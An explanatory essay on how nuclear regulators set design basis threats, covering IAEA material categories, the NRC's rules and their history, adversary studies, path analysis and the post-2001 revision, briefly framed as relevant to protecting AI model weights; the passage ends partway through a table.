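# The design basis threat: how nuclear regulators decide which attackers a facility must withstand

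## How the material category and the design basis threat answer separate questions

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the numbers, skills, weapons and tactics of the attackers that a nuclear facility's protection must defeat. Governments write these descriptions because whether a fence or guard force is strong enough depends on who attacks, so operators need to know which attackers to plan for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear facilities, has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979, according to an NRC question-and-answer page. Companies that build advanced AI models must now make a similar choice about which thieves to protect a model's weights from. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

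Nuclear regulators use the DBT together with a simpler instrument, the material category, which ranks nuclear material from I down to III by its type, enrichment and quantity. Category I material is the most useful for building a bomb. The category reflects how bad the loss of the material would be, while the DBT describes who might try to take it. Six kilograms of weapons-grade uranium therefore belong in Category I whether the building is in a quiet suburb or next to a war. The two instruments are easy to confuse because a high category and a dangerous attacker both tend to lead to more guards.

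Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. A panel of experts drafted its first recommendations on guarding nuclear material in 1972. The current edition is the fifth revision, IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which specialists usually call by its document number, INFCIRC/225. The recommendations are not binding by themselves, but IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the plan for the next revision, points out that many countries refer to them in their own laws and that the exporting countries of the Nuclear Suppliers Group use them to judge whether protection is adequate.

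A training workbook, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2011), reproduces the definitions of theft, sabotage and insider. The IAEA calls theft "unauthorized removal", which covers any unlawful taking of nuclear material. Sabotage is a deliberate act against a facility or material that could endanger staff, the public or the environment through radiation. The American term, radiological sabotage, is a little narrower because the NRC's definition, as reproduced by FindLaw, refers only to public health and safety. An insider is a person with authorized access who could attempt theft or sabotage, or help outsiders commit either.

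The IAEA separates the questions cleanly, at least on paper, in two more of the workbook's definitions. It defines the graded approach as applying protection in proportion to the possible consequences of a malicious act, without mentioning attackers. The DBT consists of the attributes of the insiders and outsiders against whom designers build and test the protection, and its definition leaves out consequences.

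### Ranking the material

NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reprints the IAEA's table of categories. Three materials matter. Uranium-235 is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium; enrichment raises that share. Plutonium and uranium-233 come out of reactors. These are the thresholds for material that has not been through a reactor, or that has but is now only weakly radioactive:

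| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
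| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The table's uranium weights include only the uranium-235 in the material. The table excludes plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238. For amounts below Category III, the IAEA recommends only "prudent management practice".

American rules use nearly the same numbers but add a way of handling mixtures. The US threshold for Category I is the formula quantity, 5,000 grams or more by this equation:

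**grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)**

Uranium-235 counts only if the uranium is enriched to 20% or more. Two kilograms of plutonium give 2.5 × 2,000 = 5,000 grams, which is exactly the threshold, so the American equation and the IAEA table agree for a single material. They can give different results when a site holds several. If a site has 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kg of plutonium, the table puts each material in Category II, but the American equation gives 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500 grams, which is a Category I quantity.

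The factor of 2.5 is the ratio of the two Category I thresholds, 5 kg to 2 kg. At the lower edge of Category II, where the IAEA thresholds are 1 kg and 500 g, FindLaw's text uses a factor of 2, and at the 15-gram edge of Category III all three materials count equally. The same definitions close a loophole by letting the NRC add up the material at sites that are close together and belong to the same licensee (the company or institution that holds the NRC license).

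Enrichment does a great deal of work in this system, as three stocks of uranium show:

- 6 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90%. The whole stock weighs about 6.7 kg and is Category I, since the threshold is 5 kg.
- 12 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 19.75%. This is high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, the name for uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which many new reactor designs need. The stock weighs about 61 kg and is Category II.
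- 12 kg of uranium-235 in ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 5%. The stock weighs 240 kg and is Category III.

The second and third stocks each contain twice as much uranium-235 as the first but rank below it, because a bomb maker would have to enrich them further, which takes an industrial plant. The table applies this reasoning with a sharp cutoff at 20%. Raising the second stock from 19.75% to 20% would move it to Category I, while no amount of uranium at 19.75% reaches that category. HALEU also falls on both sides of a lower cutoff, so twelve kilograms of uranium-235 in HALEU enriched to 9% would be Category III. In *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), the nuclear security nonprofit NTI urges the IAEA to define HALEU and sponsor research on how attractive its various forms would be to thieves. The NRC is working on its own HALEU rules.

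The table also does not account for chemical form. Plutonium metal and plutonium mixed into reactor fuel count the same, gram for gram, although a thief would first have to extract the plutonium from the fuel chemically. The US Department of Energy does take form into account. *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, a paper by Bunn, Holgate and colleagues on what the next revision should contain, calls this approach generally sensible, partly because it gives operators a financial reason to convert material into less useful forms. The paper also warns against going too far, because getting plutonium out of fresh mixed fuel is much simpler than enriching low-enriched uranium to weapons grade. It found no clear international consensus on changing the table.

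### From the category to the guards

American law sets out in order the steps that lead from a material category to specific protections such as fences and rifles, starting with possession of the material. *§ 73.20 General performance objective and requirements*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a licensee that possesses a formula quantity to have a physical protection system. The system's objective is to provide high assurance that the licensee's activities do not harm national security or put the public at unreasonable risk. That objective is far too general to design from, since an engineer cannot derive even the thickness of a door from it.

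The same section requires the licensee to design against the DBTs for theft and for radiological sabotage, which eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes. The attackers are well trained, possibly by a military, and "willing to kill or be killed". They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. They have automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, and help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may join the armed attack. The DBTs also include a truck bomb, a boat bomb and a cyber attack. The public text does not give the number of attackers.

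Once the regulator has defined the objective and the adversary, it can state the performance it wants. Section 73.20 refers to one list of capabilities for fixed sites and another for shipments, and it requires enough redundancy and diversity to keep those capabilities working. It also requires a contingency plan and a testing program that finds defects promptly. The licensee then writes security plans, which the NRC approves. The licensee largely decides how to meet the standard. The NRC describes its DBTs as performance-based requirements around which each site develops its own defensive strategy.

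Designers choose the physical barriers only after these steps. Some barriers have fixed specifications. Under the NRC's definitions, a fence counts as a physical barrier only if it is at least eight feet high and topped with barbed wire or something similar, and a vault must be windowless, with walls that delay forced entry. The material category also directly affects the layout. The IAEA's scheme puts Category I material in an inner area, which lies inside a protected area, which lies inside a limited access area. But how strong the barriers around each area must be depends on the attacker the designer has in mind, because an eight-foot fence will delay a trespasser for a minute or so and a truck bomb hardly at all.

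British practice follows the same order. The Nuclear Institute, a professional body, explains in a guide for the industry that designers first grade the possible targets by the danger to the public, then design a security system, and then assess it before anyone builds it. The institute's companion guide lists the occasions for a fresh vulnerability assessment, meaning a search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The list includes a change in a site's category and, as a separate item, a change in the DBT, as one would expect if the two are separate inputs. A site may have to rethink its defenses because a new shipment arrived, or because the government revised its view of the terrorist threat while the material stayed the same.

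### One category, several attackers

If the category is the same everywhere, protection could in principle be the same everywhere. The IAEA has never recommended that. In the second revision of its recommendations, IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, dating from 1989, it told governments to consider three things when setting requirements: the category, whether the material is in use, in storage or on the move, and the particular circumstances in the country or along the route. It also advised each government to base its system on its own assessment of the threat, and it left responsibility for the system entirely with that government. A country with armed militants and a country with none can therefore hold identical Category I stocks, apply the same table correctly, and end up with very different guard forces. (How a government gets from intelligence reports to a DBT is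 a subject in itself, on which the IAEA has published a method.)

Bunn and his coauthors think this freedom goes too far. Terrorists travel, and stolen material can end up in a bomb far from where it was stolen, so they argue that no country is safe enough to ignore certain attackers. They propose that every nuclear power plant and every Category I stock be protected against at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders who can split into more than one team, and the insider and outsiders working together. They would also include cyber attacks and drones. The insider belongs on the list because, as NTI notes, nearly every documented nuclear theft or act of sabotage whose details are known involved one.

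Bunn and colleagues wanted a universal minimum attacker in the main recommendations. NTI asks for much the same minimum in 2026 but would put it in the more detailed guides below them. The plan for the sixth revision lists insiders and emerging threats among its topics, but the IAEA wants a limited revision that mostly edits individual sentences and paragraphs and keeps the same level of detail. A minimum in the main text therefore looks unlikely, though still possible.

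A single country can also require facilities with the same category of material to withstand different attackers. Section 73.1 exempts some holders of formula quantities from defending against truck and boat bombs. Licensees in the fuel business that hold the same quantities are not exempt, even though the material is equally useful to a bomb maker in both cases.

The same attacker can also apply to several material categories. The eCFR text describes the attackers for radiological sabotage and for theft of formula quantities in almost the same words. Almost the only substantive difference in their equipment is that the saboteurs' vehicles bring them near "vital areas", the parts of a plant whose destruction could endanger the public. The NRC applies its DBT rule to fuel plants with Category I material, the highest category for theft, and to power reactors, where the fresh fuel is typically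 Category III, the lowest, so both kinds of site prepare for nearly the same attackers.

The defenders at the two sites have different goals. At the fuel plant they must keep anyone from leaving with the material, while at the reactor they must keep anyone from wrecking the equipment that cools the core. A regulator can set different goals even for theft alone, by requiring guards to stop thieves at one site and only to notice them and call the police at another. Some people in the United States proposed the second approach for mixed plutonium-uranium fuel, with local law enforcement recovering any that was stolen. Bunn and colleagues reject the idea because they think the plutonium is too easy to extract. Their argument is about the consequences of theft, so it would hold whatever attackers one assumed.

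The category table does, however, include one assumption about attackers. Fuel that has been in a reactor is intensely radioactive, and the table lets governments lower Category I or II fuel by one rank while it gives off more than one gray per hour (a measure of absorbed radiation) at a distance of one meter, on the assumption that nobody would want to carry it. But an hour at that distance may make a person ill later on and will not stop a determined thief on the spot. The 2011 revision kept this provision and added a caution. If the DBT includes people willing to carry out the attack despite the radiation, governments should carefully consider lowering the rank only where the radiation would "incapacitate the adversary before the malicious act is completed". The NRC's DBT includes such people, and Bunn and his coauthors say that almost any threat assessment would. They would turn the caution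 into a firm recommendation.

### Why sabotage needs a separate scale

The categories rank material by its usefulness for a bomb, but the harm from sabotage depends on how much radioactivity could escape and whom it would reach. A power reactor's fresh fuel, for example, is of little use to a thief. Once the fuel has been in the core, it holds a large amount of radioactive material, and an attacker who disables the cooling could release some of it without stealing anything. Irradiation may therefore lower the fuel's rank for theft while increasing the radioactivity a saboteur could release.

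As early as 1989, the IAEA warned that the category might not reflect the hazard adequately, and it recommended protecting facilities against sabotage regardless of the category of the material inside. It named reactors, separate stores of used fuel, reprocessing plants and plants that make plutonium fuel. Thieves who might want to scatter plutonium instead of building a bomb with it posed a similar problem. In a footnote to its 1989 table, the IAEA told any government that found such a threat credible to choose the category it thought fit, regardless of the plutonium thresholds. The drafters of the sixth revision still have to consider whether theft for dispersal belongs in these recommendations or in a sister document on other radioactive material.

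Regulators therefore need a different scale for sabotage. Under the 2011 recommendations, each government sets a level of "unacceptable radiological consequences", above which physical protection is warranted, and designates vital areas around the equipment and material whose sabotage could have serious results. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has separate guides for its inspectors. *Categorisation for Theft* covers the form of the material and how to add up separate holdings, while *Categorisation for Sabotage* covers how to identify vital areas. The thresholds for sabotage are less clear than those in the theft table. The IAEA has listed them for clarification in the sixth revision of the recommendations, which it hopes to publish in the second quarter of 2029.

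The two questions are also harder to separate for sabotage than for theft. Regulators can categorize plutonium or uranium by its weight and, for uranium, its enrichment, without assuming anything about the thieves. But according to the IAEA, the possible release from a reactor depends strongly on the plant's design, its safety features and the threat under consideration, so the agency recommended that safety and security specialists assess each plant together. Two intruders with hand tools might shut a reactor down and harm nobody, while a team with explosives and an insider who knows which pumps matter could do far worse at the same plant. The specialists therefore have to assume something about the attackers before they can estimate the harm.

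## The first American design basis threat and its tests, 1967 to 2001

American regulators exempted reactor owners from defending against some attackers about a decade before they specified which attackers owners had to stop. In September 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed civilian reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, adopted section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations. This rule, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), does not require a company applying to build and run a reactor to add anything to it specifically to protect against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The exemption covers sabotage as well as open attack. A companion rule, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts*, gives the same exemption to newer kinds of license.

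The enemy in question was Cuba, according to NRC officials interviewed decades later for *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. In early 1966 Florida Power & Light had applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission and United States of America* (1968), a judgment of the federal appeals court in Washington, describes what followed. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident representing himself, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. He also raised a problem that faces anyone who has to describe future attackers: the reactors would run from 1970 to 2011, so, he argued, the likelihood of an attack in 1967 was beside the point.

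The AEC told its hearing board not to consider enemy attack and gave three reasons. Nobody could accurately predict what an enemy would do, let alone design a civilian plant to withstand it. The country had long left defense against such attacks to the military and shared the burden among all its citizens. Much of the relevant information was secret, and discussing the rest at a public hearing would be unwise. When it adopted the rule, the AEC added that a reactor's massive containment building and rapid shutdown systems might help in an attack, although engineers had designed them for accidents.

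Siegel challenged the construction permits and the rule, and lost both cases. The court found that Congress had given the AEC unusually wide discretion. It accepted the AEC's view that making applicants prove their plants safe from foreign enemies throughout the plants' lifetimes would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy. An applicant did have to show that its plant was secure against its own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity". The court also thought Congress wanted private companies to keep nuclear material safe from loss or diversion, so the ruling left the AEC free to regulate against theft.

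The ruling divides responsibility by who the attacker is, regardless of the harm. This is easier to defend for bombers and missiles, which no utility could shoot down, than for three saboteurs with rifles and a foreign paymaster. The rule exempts utilities from defending against these saboteurs too, although guards who can stop three criminals can presumably stop them. The words "or other person" also left it unclear whether a terrorist group could count as an enemy of the United States, which mattered a good deal after 2001.

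### Estimating thieves when there had been no thefts

With foreign enemies excluded, the AEC still had to deal with criminals, terrorists and its licensees' own employees. The problem grew in the early 1970s because the industry planned to fuel reactors with plutonium, which would have put large amounts of bomb material into commerce. Protection at the time was poor. GAO found that one licensed plant had guards who made their rounds at predictable times, a fence with holes big enough for a person, and nuclear material in a prefabricated steel building that an intruder could easily breach. The AEC agreed that these arrangements did not meet its requirements.

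A regulator can see that a fence should not have holes without estimating who might attack, but needs such an estimate to decide how many guards to put behind it. In April 1974, a study for the AEC by David Rosenbaum and others proposed a "maximum credible threat" of 15 highly trained men, up to three of whom might work at the target plant. The regulations then in force required two guards with pistols. The figure of 15 attackers appears in a draft NRC study quoted by Tamplin and Cochran (1976) in *NRDC Statement Before the Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment*, testimony to Congress for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

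The draft NRC study arrived at smaller numbers. The agency's staff reviewed 19 earlier studies and held nine interviews with analysts from the FBI, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the police. The consensus was six to eight outsiders, very likely no more than 12, and a conspiracy of two or three insiders. The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they relied on the same thin record and had probably read many of the same studies.

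The record was thin because nobody in the United States had mounted a serious attack on a nuclear site. *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of a 1977 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counts 288 incidents directed at American nuclear facilities and related offices between 1969 and 1975. Of these, 240 were bomb threats, 14 were bombings or attempted bombings, 22 were deliberate or suspicious fires, and 12 were break-ins or other security breaches. None of them hurt anyone, but the list omits a 1971 incident in which an intruder reportedly wounded a night watchman at the Vermont Yankee plant. Jenkins (1977), in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, found no evidence that terrorist groups had tried to acquire nuclear material, and thought it impossible to say whether any ever would.

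Brian Jenkins worked at RAND, a research institute that Sandia Laboratories had hired to find a way around the shortage. Sandia was developing protection systems for the government's nuclear programs and wanted to know whom to design them against. RAND's answer was to study people who had done something similar to somebody else. DeLeon, Jenkins and colleagues (1978), in *Attributes of Potential Criminal Adversaries of U.S. Nuclear Programs*, chose major robberies and burglaries, terrorist assaults, commando raids, industrial sabotage and symbolic bombings. For an earlier summary, Fine, in *Attributes of Potential Adversaries to U.S. Nuclear Programs*, used nearly 200 of RAND's cases and drew up a typical attacker for each type of crime:

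| Crime | Cases | Typical group | Skills | Willingness to take risks | Inside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robbery | 46, including burglaries | 3–6 | Medium | Medium | Information |
| Burglary | Counted with robberies | 2–4 | High | Medium | Information |
| Terrorist assault | 32 | 3–6 | Medium | High | None |
| Bombing | 108 | 1–2 | Medium | Low | None |

Fine, of Sandia, combined these into a composite group of three to six people with automatic weapons, portable power tools, a small amount of high explosive and some help from an insider. He then built a much more dangerous group by taking the highest value found anywhere for each trait. It had 12 to 20 members, heavy weapons that take a team to operate, and possibly an aircraft. He regarded this second group as artificial because the most dedicated attackers in the data were terrorists, the most technically skilled were burglars,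 and the two qualities rarely occurred together. He expected such a group to be extremely rare outside wartime military operations. The NRC's own study, summarized in *Generic adversary characteristics*, also found no type of attacker that was strong in every respect, and it ranked open armed assault among the least likely methods.

The method was sensible, but it has two biases that do not neatly cancel out. One, which Fine pointed out himself, is that almost all the robberies and burglaries in the data had succeeded, because failures get little publicity and professional criminals tend to call off jobs that look too risky. The cases therefore show what was enough to defeat a bank vault but reveal little about what would have failed.

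The other bias is probably more serious. According to the NRC study, terrorists and organized criminals commit the resources they think a job requires. Most of the bombers in RAND's data picked targets with little or no security, where one or two people were enough. The size of these groups may therefore reflect the choice of targets more than the number of people the same organizations could have sent against a well-guarded plant. Fine warned readers not to treat his composite as a description of the threat to American nuclear programs, but a regulator who needs a number and has only one table is likely to be tempted to use it that way.

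Fine's more lasting argument was that, because guns, tools and explosives were easy to get in the United States, an attack's success usually depended on the attackers' ingenuity, skill, technical knowledge, dedication and ability to recruit an insider. He advised operators to vary their routines and to keep some features of the defenses secret even from most of the staff. RAND's *Motivations and Possible Actions of Potential Criminal Adversaries of US Nuclear Programs* (Bass, Jenkins and colleagues, 1980) examined the attackers' motives.

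### From three attackers to the rule of 1979

While RAND was still collecting data on crimes, the NRC assessed plants against a much weaker attacker. In January 1976 it began reviewing 15 facilities that held significant amounts of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Each had to withstand one dishonest employee in any position and, in a separate test, three well-trained outsiders who carried weapons that anyone could buy legally and might have an insider's help. Eight of the 15 passed both tests, according to *The Non-State Adversary*. A joint task force that the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) formed that March then drew up improvements site by site.

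In a memorandum that January, Carl Builder, the head of the NRC's safeguards division, had warned that some or even many licensed facilities might not be able to stop one insider or three outsiders, the lowest threat then under consideration. Other NRC staff were more confident. According to Tamplin and Cochran, they maintained at a meeting the following month that two guards could overcome two attackers and hold off as many as ten until help arrived. They also expected the attackers to have only small weapons such as pistols. Cochran replied that Patty Hearst, the kidnapped heiress who had joined her captors in a bank robbery, was much better armed than that.

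The NRC soon raised the standard, telling the facilities to prepare for two or more insiders conspiring with several outsiders armed with automatic rifles, recoilless rifles (light anti-tank guns) and high explosives. GAO also called for protection against a higher level of threat in *Commercial Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, a digest of a classified audit.

Congress had asked whether the NRC needed its own federal guard force. The NRC's *Security Agency Study* (1976) concluded that it did not, because properly trained and certified private guards would do as well. A federal force for 150 reactors and 10 fuel plants might need about 6,000 guards, and the NRC then employed only about 2,250 people. The study conceded that private guards could not use automatic rifles such as the M-16 without new legislation. The decision to rely on private guards had a lasting effect on the DBT, because the defenders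 would be company employees with only the weapons and powers the law gave them.

Tamplin and Cochran instead concluded from the same facts that it would be better to do without the plutonium industry. They argued that if facilities had to withstand the maximum credible threat, they would become armed camps, and that security checks on workers and surveillance of suspected terrorists would damage civil liberties. They also complained that the people who promised to keep the risk acceptably low never said how many thefts or nuclear explosions per decade would be acceptable. A DBT does not answer that complaint, because it lists the attackers a plant must defeat but does not state how often stronger ones might come.

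The NRC's first DBTs, from 1979, covered radiological sabotage and the theft of a formula quantity. The attackers in the sabotage version were several people with military training, automatic weapons, explosives and inside help. *Brief for Petitioners Public Citizen, Inc* (Nelson and Rosenbaum, 2007) quotes that version's central phrase, a "determined violent external assault". (This Rosenbaum is a lawyer, not the Rosenbaum who wrote the 1974 study.) In the theft version, the attackers could also split into two or more teams, and employees might conspire with one another. Neither version mentioned a truck bomb. The exemption for attacks by enemies of the United States stayed in force.

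Whether a company faced a DBT for theft depended on the category of its material. A plant holding 5,100 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium had to be able to defeat the team of trained attackers, but one holding 4,900 grams fell into Category II and came under section 73.67, which describes no such team. The section's objectives, which also apply to Category III, are to minimize the chance of theft, in keeping with the possible consequences, and to help find and recover missing material. The licensee must detect intruders and any removal of material early and alert the police or another response force to recover it, but does not have to defeat the attackers itself.

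The graded approach calls for a lower standard where there is less material, and most of the difference between Categories I and III is easy to justify. But at the Category I threshold, protection drops more steeply than the danger does. A thief can combine material from two Category II sites in different cities into a formula quantity without ever facing the defenses that the theft DBT requires. Power reactors had to defend against the sabotage DBT whatever the category of their fuel.

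The NRC also specified some of the defenses at reactors directly. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2008) describes the regulations in place before September 2001, under which each site had an outer zone under the owner's control, a protected area inside it, and vital areas inside that. The number of armed responders on hand was nominally ten and could never fall below five.

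### How path analysis turns an attacker into a number

Sandia developed a method, usually called path analysis, for working out whether a particular set of fences, alarms and guards would stop the attackers in a DBT. The analyst lists the routes from the edge of the site to the target and divides each into steps. Every step gets a time and a probability that sensors will detect the attackers there. The protection works if the guards receive an alarm early enough to reach the attackers before they finish, and if the guards then win. For a single path:

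**effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization**

Interruption means the guards arrive in time. Neutralization means they then stop the attackers by killing them, capturing them or driving them off.

Take an invented reactor whose guards need 180 seconds to get into position after an alarm. The attackers want to wreck a set of cooling pumps, and their path looks like this:

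| Step | Time the step takes | Time left when it begins | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the outer fence | 30 s | 300 s | 0.75 |
| Run to the pump building | 40 s | 270 s | 0 |
| Break through the outer door | 60 s | 230 s | 0.60 |
| Break through the inner door | 120 s | 170 s | 0.99 |
| Wreck the pumps | 50 s | 50 s | 0 |

The best sensor on this path, at the inner door, sounds too late to help, because the attackers then need another 170 seconds and the guards need 180. Only the sensors at the fence and the outer door give a warning in time. If these two work independently, the chance that both miss the attackers is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, so the probability of interruption is 0.9. If the guards, once in position, beat this group of attackers 80% of the time, the effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

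If the attackers have more people and better weapons, the guards' chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the effectiveness falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although nothing at the plant has changed. If they also have explosives, they get through the outer door in 5 seconds instead of 60. The alarm on that door then leaves the guards only 175 seconds, which is not enough. Only the fence sensor can detect the attackers in time, so the effectiveness falls to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

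The choice of DBT therefore affects the calculation in several places. The attackers' numbers and guns mostly affect who wins the fight, while their tools, vehicles and inside help mostly affect whether the guards arrive in time. A plant's good score applies only to the attackers in the DBT, and the formula does not account for how likely an attack is. Because attackers can choose their route, analysts judge a site by its weakest path, so a strong front gate does not make up for a poor back fence.

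The probability of neutralization is harder to measure than the probability of interruption. Engineers can trigger a sensor a thousand times and count the failures, or time a crew cutting through a door, but they can't repeat a real gunfight that way. The NRC staff's claim that two guards could hold off ten attackers was in effect a guess at the probability of neutralization, apparently without much evidence behind it. The NRC said in its 1976 study that barriers and detection systems perform more predictably than guards, private or federal, because people lose alertness and motivation. It also found no reliable way to get substantial police forces to every site within minutes, and concluded that security plans should rely on the defenders already there to hold out until help came.

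### The truck bomb

The 1979 DBT assumed that attackers would bring only what they could carry. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, a change that GAO attributes to two incidents in February 1993. A man drove his car through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and into a turbine building, and later that month terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. The car carried no bomb and the New York bombers had no interest in reactors, but the incidents showed that a vehicle could break into a nuclear plant and that terrorists could carry out a vehicle bombing in the United States.

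The amendment of August 1994 added a land vehicle to the threat, which saboteurs could use to carry people and equipment close to a plant's vital areas or fill with explosives. The vehicle made part of the old timetable obsolete, since a driver might take five seconds to cross ground that had taken a runner 40. A driver could also detonate a bomb at the right spot before any guard could fire, so a plant needs barriers strong enough to stop a vehicle while it is still too far away to do serious damage.

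The NRC had been reviewing the terrorist threat regularly since the late 1970s, twice a year according to GAO, but it expanded the DBT only after somebody had carried out the new kind of attack. This is a fairly natural result of inferring future attackers from past ones.

### The mock attacks and who should run them

The NRC's best evidence about whether guards would defeat an attack came from its Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, a program of force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team stages a mock attack on a plant. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman 2026) gives the fullest figures. Lyman, a critic of the agency, directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The NRC supplied the attackers and used intelligence to choose the scenarios, with help from contractors who had served in the US Special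 Forces. The attackers won if they could simulate destroying enough safety equipment to stop the cooling of the reactor core. Specialists call such a combination a target set, and the defenders have to save at least one item in every set.

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the mock attackers had won at 27 of them, or 47%. The plants had strengthened their security before the tests, so they were probably weaker on an ordinary day. However, real attackers would not necessarily have won as often, because few criminals could match the professional help the NRC's team had in looking for weak points. The program was meant to find those weak points, and it found them at nearly half of the tested plants, all of which were supposed to be able to defeat the DBT.

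Lyman writes that the industry was embarrassed and pressed the NRC to end the program, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. Captain David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the test team, filed a formal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision. The dissenters then took their concerns to the press, and after the story came out, the NRC reinstated the program. It also began a review of how the tests worked and decided to write new regulations for future tests.

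The plant owners and their lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. The case for this is better than Lyman allows when he presents it as a way to arrange easier tests. According to GAO, the NRC held exercises at each site only about once every eight years, and in that time a guard force can lose many of its people and much of its skill. Plants can run their own exercises far more often. The licensee is also responsible for designing the defense, and its staff know the site better than any visiting team.

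Whoever picks the path largely determines the result. Path analysis rates a site by its weakest route, and a company that pays for any repairs has a reason, perhaps not fully acknowledged, to test a stronger one. The argument for frequent practice also does not require the NRC to give up its own tests, since a plant could drill every few months and still face outside attackers in an NRC test every few years. In a second dissent, Orrik called the industry's plan "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC set his objections aside and was on course to adopt the plan when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. It did not approve a switch to exercises run by the plants until April 2026.

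## How the NRC revised the threat after September 11, 2001

After the attacks, the NRC ordered more protection more than a year before it revised its description of the attackers a plant must withstand. In February 2002 it told reactor owners to work out how they would keep the core and the spent fuel cool if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the plant, using equipment they already had or could easily get. The same order told them to look for weaknesses in their computer systems, according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that later put the new threat into regulation. The NRC could issue such orders fairly quickly because a plant needs a plan for cooling its core after a large fire, regardless of who started it. The NRC did not decide how many attackers to expect, or with what weapons, until April 29, 2003.

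### How the staff screened intelligence

The NRC gathers no intelligence of its own. Its threat assessment staff read what the intelligence agencies and the police send them, and very little of that concerns nuclear plants. The staff therefore had to judge whether terrorists could do at a guarded plant in the United States what they had done elsewhere. They used a screening procedure that they had begun to develop in 1999, and that GAO reconstructed in its 2006 report on the revision.

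When a group abroad has used a weapon, the NRC staff immediately rule it out if the DBT already includes it or if a foreign army would be more likely to use it than a terrorist group. Otherwise they ask who used it, where, how often and against what kind of target, and whether others could buy it on the open or black market. Use in a civil war presumably counts for less than use in North America, because the NRC thinks terrorists in the United States would find it harder to stay hidden and supplied. The staff also ask whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. The Chechen rebels who seized a Moscow theater in October 2002, for example, chose a target with much less security.

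RAND's data on bombings in the 1970s had the same weakness. Asking about the target helps, but it cannot make up for the missing cases of attacks on well-guarded sites. The NRC concedes that terrorists had attacked few protected facilities.

To set the number of attackers, the staff analyzed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few very large ones. They compared the results with attacks on protected sites and with terrorists' own training manuals. The number they chose falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but rejected it because the authorities would be more likely to catch a larger cell before it struck. They also concluded that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily all attack one plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO they had nothing to contradict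 the number but stressed how uncertain it was.

Nineteen men carried out the attacks of September 11, but the number per attack depends on what counts as one attack. The government's official terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, which makes fewer than five men per attack, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. The NRC has never published the number of attackers it assumes. The figures in the public record of the rule come from commenters who wanted a higher number. Some asked for 19 attackers, and others for several large groups totaling up to two dozen.

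The staff relied more on judgment for other features. To set the weight each attacker could carry, they drew on their own experience and that of contractors with security backgrounds, reasoning that heavily loaded attackers move slowly. They based the size of the boat bomb partly on what terrorists had used and partly on what it would take to damage a plant's cooling water intake, since a larger bomb would do little more damage. That second consideration concerns the target, although a DBT is supposed to describe only the attackers.

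### What changed between January and April 2003

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to plant owners, the Nuclear Energy Institute, other federal agencies and the affected states. They asked the industry what private guards could reasonably defend against and what the defenses would cost. The staff revised the draft over the next three months, and the commissioners then changed it again. GAO compared the versions without disclosing the secret details:

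| Feature | Industry's objection to the January draft | Staff's recommendation in April | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None that GAO lists | Raised it to within the range of most terrorist cells | Accepted it |
| Vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, the authorities would probably detect it, and some sites lacked land for barriers | Cut it to the size the industry proposed | Accepted the smaller size, though one commissioner wanted the larger |
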